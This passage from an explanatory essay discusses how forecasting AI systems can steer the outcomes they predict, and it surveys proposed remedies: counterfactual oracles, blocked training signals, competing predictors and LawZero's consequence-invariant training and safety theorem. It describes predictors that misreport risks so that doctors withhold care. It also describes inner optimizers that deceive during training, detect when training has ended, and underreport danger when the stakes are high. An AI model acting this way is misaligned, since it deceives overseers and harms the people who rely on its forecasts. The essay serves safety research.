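Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this worry in a short story, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine meant only to predict accurately. But when the machine predicts that stocks will rise, investors believe it and buy, which makes stocks rise. The characters argue about whether a system that learns by reducing its errors would come to exploit this effect. The story is an argument, not evidence, but it identifies a gap in the claim that a system built for accuracy must be harmless.

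Steven Byrnes describes a possible mechanism in *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. He imagines a system that learns by filling in missing words, whose users ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ..." and then feed it journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be baffling, while articles about hematite are clear. The system considers several possible versions of the upcoming text and picks the most coherent one. It may name hematite because the articles that follow will be easier to predict, even if pyrite is the better completion. It would be choosing an answer partly for its effects, although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

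A reader of Byrnes's post objected that gradient descent does not teach a system to give strange answers that make later words easier to predict. The procedure compares each prediction with the text that appeared and makes that text more likely next time. A strange answer is still a bad prediction of the current word, so training discourages it. Byrnes accepted that a consistent set of probabilities would not favour hematite just because it made later text easier to predict. If the system is sure that naming pyrite leads to confusing articles, it should expect confusing articles rather than lower its estimate for pyrite. He replied that a system relying on rough search and rules of thumb might lower that estimate anyway, a kind of mistake people often make.

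In the bank example, the forecast that the newspaper settles on depends on the training method. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast each week for a similar bank, records whether a run occurs, and moves its next forecast a little towards the outcome. The update doesn't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. The forecast rises when runs are more common than predicted and falls when they are less common, so on average it stops moving at 0.67, the honest forecast.

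Now suppose the newspaper tries slightly different forecasts and keeps whichever scores better. If it starts at 0.67, each higher forecast scores a little better, and its forecast drifts up to 1. If it starts below 0.375, lower forecasts score better, and its forecast drifts down to 0, which tells customers there is no danger when the chance of a run is 0.2. Both procedures use the same proper scoring rule and the same outcomes, but only the second rewards the forecast's influence.

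Repeatedly fitting a new model to recent data works like the weekly updates. If a predictor learns from a time when nobody published forecasts and the chance of a run was 0.2, its first published forecast is 0.2. This raises the true chance to 0.34, so retraining produces a forecast of 0.34, then 0.44, then 0.51, and each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to 0.67. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the forecasts' influence is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. If people react more strongly, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to the large class of algorithms that learn as data arrive and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

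This is reassuring about pure predictors, since their training resembles the first procedure more than the second. LawZero's plan to keep the effects of deployed answers out of training would remove the reward for steering readers altogether. But developers can bring the reward back without noticing. If they release ten versions of a predictor and keep the one with the best record, they favour whichever version makes its readers' behaviour easiest to predict, even if gradient descent produced all ten. Separately, a predictor could acquire a hidden aim in training and use its influence to pursue that aim.

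Influence can also build up when nobody selects for it. Suppose a manager regularly asks a predictor what she will do next and tends to follow its answer. Following the answers makes her behaviour more regular. As the predictor learns from that behaviour, its answers become more confident, and she trusts them more. After a year the predictor may be extremely accurate about her, although nobody intended to make her predictable.

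### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even the honest forecast in the bank example does harm, because it leaves the bank with a 0.67 chance of a run, while a forecast of 0 would have left it with a 0.2 chance. A more realistic example comes from medicine, where doctors often choose a treatment partly based on a statistical model's prediction of how the patient will fare. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can make patients worse off and still look successful.

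Their example concerns radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised a hospital to give it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model trained on past records predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

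Some invented figures show how this could escape notice. Suppose the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and 60 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months, compared with 40 of every 100 with fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go without radiotherapy, and only 25 of every 100 survive. Among 200 patients, 100 with each kind of tumour, the policy therefore causes 15 extra deaths within six months. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. This measure rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

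In this case the model would fail a calibration check, since it predicted 40% survival for patients who now survive 25% of the time. But a model can also fail this check because it helped patients. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk of heart attack by prescribing a drug that works, fewer patients have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome.

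Retraining the hospital's model would stop the alarm without removing the harm. A new model fitted to the latest records would predict 25% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy from these patients, and 25% would survive. The forecast would now be honest, calibrated and self-consistent, but it would help sustain a bad policy.

van Amsterdam and colleagues support their theorems with simulations and use no patient records, so they don't show how often this happens. They also assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Within those limits, harmful models with rising accuracy appeared without extreme assumptions about the treatment, and in some cases the measure of accuracy rose by more than 0.1. The best check they recommend is a trial that gives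 the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and then compares how the patients do.

In intensive care, acting on a forecast can also remove the evidence that it was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient's death then matches the prediction even if the patient could have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem in choosing patients for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model rules out stem-cell transplant patients because few of them used to survive, doctors may never learn that better machines could now save them.

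All of this could happen with a pure predictor, since none of it requires the predictor to have an aim. If asked whether a patient will survive, it would have to account for the treatment that its answer leads doctors to choose. The hospital needed to know how each patient would fare with and without radiotherapy, and a single survival forecast, even an accurate one, doesn't provide that comparison.

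### Persuasive explanations

How much a forecast influences people depends on how readily they believe it, and AI systems can be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 17 language models discussed 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Training a model further after its initial training looked like a more promising way to make it persuasive than making it larger. Models also became more persuasive when their instructions or training led them to put more information into their replies.

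The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate statements, and the training methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Judging a system's answers by how convincing people find them may therefore favor inaccurate answers.

These results apply only partly to a pure predictor. The models in the experiments held conversations about political opinions, and some had been trained or instructed to be persuasive. A predictor has no reason to take a side. Supplying information was also one of the main ways the language models persuaded people, and a bare forecast of "0.67" contains very little.

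But LawZero's design adds an explanation to the number, and the explanation supplies that kind of detail. Suppose a bare forecast has the weaker effect on the bank's customers, so that the true chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.3q, while a forecast with a page of well-chosen reasons has the stronger effect, 0.2 + 0.7q. The self-consistent forecast then rises from 0.29 to 0.67. Both forecasts are honest and every reason on the page may be true, but the explanation has more than doubled the chance of a run. The experiments tested arguments about politics, so they don't measure how large this effect would be for numerical forecasts.

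The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is easier to avoid. It would arise if developers selected a predictor's explanations by how often readers accepted them. LawZero's training objective favours explanations that help to account for the data, so it does not reward an explanation for being convincing. Developers could reintroduce the trade-off later if they used customers' ratings to choose which version of the system to sell.

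## Ways to remove the reward for influence

A forecaster gains from influencing its readers only if its score depends on what they do after reading the forecast. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this dependence. The proposals lead to different forecasts, so developers who choose one are also choosing which question the predictor answers.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

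Armstrong and O'Rourke, whose 2017 paper models the oracle as an agent that tries to escape, call their first design a counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will see the answer. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. If no erasure occurs, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer afterwards. The reward is

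R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can be rewarded only for hidden answers, and a hidden answer can't change F, so the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. For the bank whose customers react to the newspaper, that is 0.2. An answer that would persuade a reader to release the oracle earns it no extra reward, because nobody reads the answers that are rewarded.

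The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody published it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 receives a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

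This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose the chemical plant's operators will vent the compound tonight unless someone warns them. The oracle's best answer is 0.875, the chance of injury if nobody reads the warning. That is still the best answer even if everyone who reads it would cancel the release.

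But the oracle can learn this only from real cases in which nobody received a warning. If an erasure follows one question in 100, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. If the risk were 0.875 every time, hiding those 1,000 warnings would lead to injuries on about 875 nights. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real warnings by placing the erasure only inside the system's planning model, although the answer is then only as good as that model.

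People also have to go without the answer when it is hidden. If they instead ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer becomes a forecast for a world in which they read the second oracle's reply.

### Restricting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that the developers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The oracle then cannot compose a persuasive message. A pure predictor that reports only a probability is already close to this design, because a probability rounded to two decimal places has only 101 possible values. It carries less than seven bits of information, far less than a page of explanation.

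Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. If they ask two oracles for half the answer each, the oracles could jointly produce a harmful ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the developers to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

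A short list limits how the oracle can influence the outcome but still rewards it for doing so. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is 1, which would probably be on any list. The design works best when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is right, and worst when naming a possibility makes it likely, as when an oracle names the share whose price will rise most and investors rush to buy it.

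### Blocking the training signal

Developers can also publish every forecast but block the part of the training signal that passes through readers' reactions. A new forecast then improves the score only by coming closer to the current chance of a run. The newspaper's weekly updates already work this way, which is why they settle at 0.67. Oesterheld and colleagues show that judging forecasts by this standard rewards self-consistent ones.

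The counterfactual oracle would report 0.2 for the same bank. Both forecasts are honest, but 0.67 is the chance of a run if the forecast is published, and 0.2 is the chance if it isn't.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalized this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Their objective gives a system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, it scores the system's actions as if the delicate part were as it would be under some default action. A news recommender could earn credit for finding an article that a reader already wants, but not for changing the reader's tastes to make them easier to satisfy.

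The choice of default matters a great deal if the outcome is sensitive to how readers react. The best forecast for the bank is 0.2 when the default is to publish nothing, but repeated training moves the forecast towards 0.67 when the default is last week's forecast.

This method needs a causal model of what people would have done after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects over more than one time step. Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't prevent accidental influence, so the method best suits things that are hard to change by accident. They compare such a case to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The bank is more fragile, since even an honest forecast more than triples the chance of a run.

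Blocking the signal may not be enough if the system finds another route to a better score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four such routes. A model might search through answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Competition or selection might favour models whose forecasts influence people. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts have effects. Developers might also build powerful models by a method other than gradient descent.

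### Competing predictors

Hudson's own remedy is meant to work even if a predictor tries to maximise its score. The main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care.

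The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and then choose. This removes the original problem, because neither forecast changes the risk under the treatment it describes. But the predictor can still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. If it honestly reports a risk of 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, the hospital gives extra care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 0.95, the hospital withholds extra care and the expected loss is 0.09. Nobody finds out that the claim was false, because the patient never gets extra care.

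Hudson cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm showing that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead a single predictor to reveal the best option if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

Hudson overcomes this by scoring predictors against each other. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Suppose A and B both know the true risks and report that the risk without extra care is 0.9. The hospital averages their forecasts and chooses the treatment with the lower risk.

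| A's forecast with extra care | B's forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | A's loss | B's loss | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |

Withholding care makes the outcome easier to predict, but this helps A and B equally, so neither gains a lead. If both lie together, either one can switch to the truth and win by 0.56. Hudson proves that whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the hospital chooses the best treatment and both forecasts for that treatment are honest. Forecasts for the treatment it doesn't choose may still be wrong. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule gives such a guarantee, so these incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

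Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, deliberately designed so that training rewarded influence. Without competition, predictors became better at forecasting the outcome of the chosen action, partly by steering the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

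A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Blocking the training signal reduced the manipulation. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further, while competition between identical forecasts worked about as well as blocking the signal. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very simple environment.

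The theorem also assumes that the predictors know the same things. Suppose B knows nothing about the patient and always reports 0.5, for a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. If A is honest, the hospital gives extra care and A's expected loss is 0.09 lower than B's. If A instead claims 0.95 with extra care, the average of the two predictions is 0.725 with extra care and 0.7 without, so the hospital withholds it. A's expected loss is then 0.16 lower than B's, so A again does better by manipulating the decision. Using two copies of one model should reduce the difference in knowledge, but the copies probably also share the same mistakes.

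The options have to be specific, too. If "extra care" covers several treatments, a forecast can still influence which one the doctors use. Hudson shows that searching a detailed list need not take too many comparisons. The hospital could find the best of 1,000 treatments in about ten by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero tries to avoid training a predictor that pursues a score through its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues first separate the network's estimate from the answer that the surrounding code releases. They treat the release as an intervention, as in the guardrail, so it can affect later events but not earlier ones.

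When the code evaluates whether to release a forecast of 0.9 for a bank run, the predictor should account for the withdrawals that the number would cause. It must not infer from the number that the bank's accounts look bad, as a reader might, because a high forecast could then count as evidence for itself.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal based on the consequences of releasing answers, whether real or predicted. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions of it. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for departing from the posterior, but not for causing an unwanted outcome.

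One way to remove the reward for influence is to split the loss into two parts. The first part trains the network to explain the existing records. The second trains it to forecast the future from those explanations, with a block that stops forecasting errors from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this method meets their formal definition of consequence-invariant training.

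That definition uses an operation called shuffling, which applies to the set of all possible worlds, each with its prior probability. A shuffle exchanges worlds that share the same past but have different futures, without changing the probability of any event. For example, a shuffle could turn every future coin toss from heads to tails and vice versa. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same way.

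A training method that rewarded predictors for causing heads would fail this test, because it would favor a predictor that caused heads over its counterpart that caused tails. The exact posterior passes, since a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the past data. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question also passes, so the test measures neutrality between futures rather than accuracy. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process, because a partly trained network will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

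The main illustration is a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor publishes a probability that the marker will go right, and this becomes the actual probability as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the predictor could steer the marker without a check on its accuracy detecting it.

One possible shuffle swaps left and right, so a consequence-invariant predictor's pull to the right at +5 must equal its pull to the left at −5. The table shows three possible steering strategies.

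| Target | Chance of a step right at −5 | Chance of a step right at +5 | Equal and opposite pulls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The nearer of −10 and +10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |

The rule excludes steering towards +10 from both sides, because that requires a pull to the right at both −5 and +5. It allows steering towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because its mirror image is the same. It also allows a predictor to drive the marker away from the centre, as long as it favours neither side.

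More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a loop and starts at a random position. Every rotation of the loop is then a valid shuffle, so the predictor can't favour any position.

Most real dangers have no such mirror image. If a bank run has a prior probability of 0.2, a shuffle can't exchange "run" and "no run", because their probabilities differ. It could exchange the run with an equally likely part of the futures without one, but the test compares answers to questions, and there may be no question that picks out that part. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many symmetries the predictor's language can express, which they don't analyse. They also say that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour. The informal ban on consequence-based signals is therefore easier to apply than the formal definition,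 and the exact relationship between the two is still an open question. Both support LawZero's bound on how often training produces a dangerous predictor.

### Choosing between self-consistent forecasts

Even if a predictor has no interest in the outcome, someone else may have to choose between several honest forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry this week. If the forecast is below 0.5, drivers behave as usual and the chance is 0.2. If it is 0.5 or higher, they all fill their tanks and the chance is 0.98. Both 0.2 and 0.98 are self-consistent, so either would be an honest forecast.

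A one-line rule that picks the forecast with the better expected score would choose the higher forecast and make the shortage nearly certain, even if the training signal doesn't reward influence. The expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, for the lower forecast and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, for the higher one. The expected logarithmic losses are about 0.50 and 0.10, so the choice is the same.

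Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited rules for this choice. For example, the code may prefer the forecast with the lower estimated probability of the harmful event. If that event includes a fuel shortage, the code publishes 0.2. The guardrail would also withhold 0.98, because publishing it would raise the log-odds of a shortage by about 5.3. If the people who defined the harmful event considered only injuries, perhaps neither safeguard would apply.

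Whoever writes the rule then exercises the influence that the predictor gave up. This seems acceptable for petrol, since almost everybody prefers full stations, but an election is harder. Suppose voters like to back the likely winner, and forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 for one candidate are both self-consistent. Both have the same expected Brier loss and neither involves obvious harm, but the choice between them could decide who governs. An audit can show who wrote the rule and what it does, but can't make the choice neutral. Withholding the forecast may be the fairest option, although an organisation that sells forecasts has a reason to resist it.

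When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could release the one that comes closest. At the plant, where the operators vent the compound only if the forecast is below 0.1, the closest forecast is 0.1. It greatly overstates the true risk of 0.001, but the compound stays in the tank.

The same rule would be deadly in Hudson's intensive care unit. A forecast of 0.7 leads to a risk of 0.9, an error of 0.2, while any higher forecast is off by more than 0.5. The code would therefore release 0.7, and the patient would go without extra care. A rule based on harm could release a number above 0.7, but that number would be false and the code would be selecting it for its effect. Asking for the risk under each treatment is better, because both answers can be correct and the doctors choose the treatment themselves.

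### Influence that returns through retraining

LawZero's predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so the effects of its answers can't enter the same training run. But Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a future run, and earlier forecasts may have influenced what those observations describe.

If the newspaper once published 0.98, for example, the next dataset will probably contain a fuel shortage. A predictor that overlooked the newspaper's role might conclude that shortages are common and help cause another. Contextualization offers some protection, because the dataset can record what the newspaper published and when. The predictor could then learn that the forecast caused the rush. But it would need records of weeks with different forecasts, or with none, to separate this effect from other causes.

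Earlier forecasts can also determine which records exist. If a forecast leads the plant's operators to cancel a release, there is no outcome to learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, describes loops in which people make decisions based on a model's predictions, and those decisions then shape the model's later training data.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether training would lead a model to exploit this kind of influence. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best honest prediction for each was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable in the next round. The model could therefore make its next task easier by accepting a worse score in the current round.

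Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to sacrifice accuracy in order to change their future data. But when Krueger and colleagues trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, large groups of models often did learn this, even when selection took place after every round. They suggest that a model that manipulates the data in one round probably did so in the round before, and so tends to be benefiting from the earlier manipulation when selection takes place.

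A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Selection between models improved accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate models could not exploit the effect.

The researchers tried rotating the models between copies of the environment, so that each model's influence benefited whichever model came next. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service. LawZero bans choosing between versions by their performance after release, which removes this kind of selection inside a company, but customers can still abandon one company's predictor for another with a better record.

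More recent work concerns what happens when developers simply keep retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, divides an outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that the previous forecast caused. For a website that promotes the videos it expects people to watch, the first part might be a video's quality and the second the extra viewing that promotion brings. In the simplest case,

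next forecast = (s + β × last forecast) / (1 + δ),

where s is the stable part, β is the strength of the forecast's influence, and δ is a penalty that developers can add to discourage large forecasts.

Suppose s is 1 minute of viewing and β is 1.5. Without a penalty, forecasts that start at 0 rise to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 minutes, and keep rising. With δ set to 1, they settle at 2 minutes. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty controls positive influence of this kind at any strength, and that the final forecast is proportional to the stable part.

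But the final forecast is not honest, because when the website predicts 2 minutes, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. The penalty makes retraining stable by making the model permanently underestimate. That may be good enough for ranking videos if influence is equally strong for all of them, but it would be a poor way to report the chance of injuries.

Hardt's method for measuring influence is more useful when applied to an honest predictor. Without a penalty, successive forecasts for the bank are 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438. The forecast rises by 0.14 and then by 0.098, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.7, the strength of the forecast's influence. Developers can then calculate the chance of a run without a forecast as 0.34 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.2. This matches the counterfactual oracle's answer and doesn't require hiding any forecasts.

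The calculation assumes that people's reactions follow a straight line and don't change over time. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the influence if the reactions or the underlying risk change between rounds. Real estimates also contain errors, which can carry over into later rounds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies how this uncertainty spreads, including in language-model systems that help produce their own later training data. Developers who can't rely on stable reactions could withhold a few forecasts at random and compare the outcomes, but some readers would then miss a warning they needed.

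## Whether training could still produce hidden aims

Even if nothing in training rewards influence, a network could acquire an aim by accident, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, but it doesn't determine how the network computes those outputs. The network might search through possibilities for the one that best serves some goal, in which case it contains an inner optimizer. That goal can differ from the one its developers intended, as long as both lead to the same outputs during training.

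Hubinger and colleagues worried most about an inner optimizer that had a goal in the outside world and some understanding that it was in training. It would perform well so that training would not change its goal. At the chemical plant, such a predictor would give good probabilities for thousands of questions about weather, chemistry and hospital admissions. It would report 0.01 instead of 0.875 only when the operators' decision mattered to its goal, so its average accuracy would look excellent.

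### Why a predictor might contain a planner

People and companies make plans, so a system that predicts them must work out what a planner would do. The most efficient way may be to have planning machinery of its own and run it with someone else's goals. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues more broadly that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. One reader objected that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than trapping an agent in a box and ordering it to predict. The objection describes training correctly but doesn't settle what kind of model fits best.

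A predictor can forecast a thief's next move without having goals of its own. The worry is that little more might be needed for it to develop them. In an online discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a reader suggested that knowledge about agents could "jump the gap", so that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply the same pattern to itself.

LawZero's predictor would find this kind of deception harder than a chatbot would. It has no memory, so it gives the same answer to the same question in training and in use. An inner optimizer would have to recognise from the question alone that training was over. The question might reveal this by describing events later than anything in the dataset. Researchers at LawZero also reported in 2026 that language models can recognise dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and random noise added to their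 internal activity. Because developers have used dropout in training, the researchers discuss a possible "training awareness" signal that doesn't depend on the text. An inner optimizer could use such a signal to decide when to behave well, although the signal is not itself an aim.

### Strategic agents inside an ideal posterior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, argued that even a perfect Bayesian calculation might be manipulated. He considered a prior over all computer programs that gives more weight to shorter ones, as LawZero's prior does. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these universes. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using this kind of prior to make important decisions. They could then write accurate predictions of that person's data in an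 easily located part of their universe, and switch to a false prediction when it would serve them. Until the switch, the hypothesis that the data came from their universe would fit every record.

The effect on a forecast depends on how long the programs are. Suppose an ordinary causal model and a strategic hypothesis both fit all the plant's records, but the ordinary model gives injury a probability of 0.875 and the strategic one 0.001. If the ordinary model is five bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight, and the combined probability is about 0.85. If the strategic hypothesis is five bits shorter, the combined probability is about 0.03. More records of the same kind wouldn't change this. Christiano thought the strategic hypothesis might be the shorter one, because an ordinary model has to specify where in the world the data come from, whereas the beings could work out which data were worth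 predicting.

Nobody knows whether such hypotheses would have much weight, and the argument concerns a calculation that no computer can carry out. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could find out by asking the predictor for its explanations. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

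The point about the guardrail applies to a saboteur at the plant, whose actions are part of what the predictor forecasts, but not to Christiano's beings, who exert influence through the forecast itself. Their hypothesis assigns injury a low probability because they chose that number.

Another part of the design may offer some protection, although Bengio and colleagues don't present it as a reply to Christiano. They require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, just as the same chemistry governs last year's releases and tonight's. This requirement excludes a hypothesis that predicts normally until a certain date and then changes. It might still allow a hypothesis with one fixed rule, to predict correctly unless the stakes are exceptionally high, if no past record had triggered the exception.

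### LawZero's safety theorem

LawZero's main safety argument concerns the network's departures from the posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as starting from a random network, which is too incoherent to pursue anything, and moving towards a disinterested posterior. On their account, neither has goals, so a hidden aim would have to appear during training.

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause one, a predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly, in answers that fit together and keep a harmful plan going. They argue that very few predictors do this, and that consequence-invariant training does not push a predictor towards becoming one of them, because it never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause.

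A predictor is defined as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would push the added risk of the whole deployment above the limit, A_safe. The definition doesn't mention motives, so it covers both an inner optimizer and a misunderstanding that happens to have the same effect.

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior according to the training objective. It then uses two quantities:

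- R_shell describes random networks before training. Within each band, some fraction of them is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- C_bad describes what training does to those fractions. At every step and in every band, training can multiply the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

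To prove it, write the probability of a dangerous predictor as a sum over bands:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

P(dangerous | band) is at most C_bad times the dangerous fraction among random networks in that band, by the definition of C_bad. The fraction among random networks is at most R_shell, by the definition of R_shell, so P(dangerous | band) is at most C_bad × R_shell for every band. The band probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

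Some invented figures show how this works with three bands and a C_bad of 100.

| Loss band | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous per million random networks | Most per million after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| Middle | 30% | 4 | 400 |
| High | 20% | 2 | 200 |

The weighted average of the last column is 210 per million. The theorem's bound is 100 × 4, or 400 per million, because it uses the worst band throughout.

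The proof is sound, but whether its bound is useful depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues formally require only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad ten million, the bound would be 10, which doesn't restrict a probability. They expect C_bad to be small because training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something training responds to, such as accuracy or coherence.

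Bengio told 80,000 Hours that injecting noise into training helps secure the guarantee. The paper says only that noise may dilute an accidental concentration of dangerous predictors, and that its effect on C_bad still needs study.

### Random networks that predict well

In the same interview, Bengio explained the guarantee by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical random network seems harmless because its answers are nonsense, but its loss is also high. R_shell covers every band, so dangerous predictors must also be rare among the random networks that happen to predict almost as well as the posterior. Drawing weights at random would practically never produce a network that predicts this well.

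Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. But good predictors also fill a tiny part of that space, so the theorem needs the stronger claim that dangerous predictors are rare even among the good ones.

A reader of the 2025 proposal imagined a developer who, instead of using gradient descent, keeps drawing random weights until the loss is low. The reader doubted that people would consider this any safer. In the theorem's terms, this procedure has a C_bad of 1, because it favours nothing within a band. If the result could still easily be dangerous, R_shell is large and removing bad training signals doesn't solve the problem.

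Dangerous predictors may be much more common among networks that start from an existing language model than among random networks, which is another reason to train from scratch.

### Ten thousand errors or one shared cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate R_shell with their example of the mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users would take about 100 critical replies to each, and the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that would make all of them is

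0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence. A predictor with a single misconception, for example that users who come to depend on the chatbot are recovering, could approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors shared this misconception, at least 1% would be dangerous.

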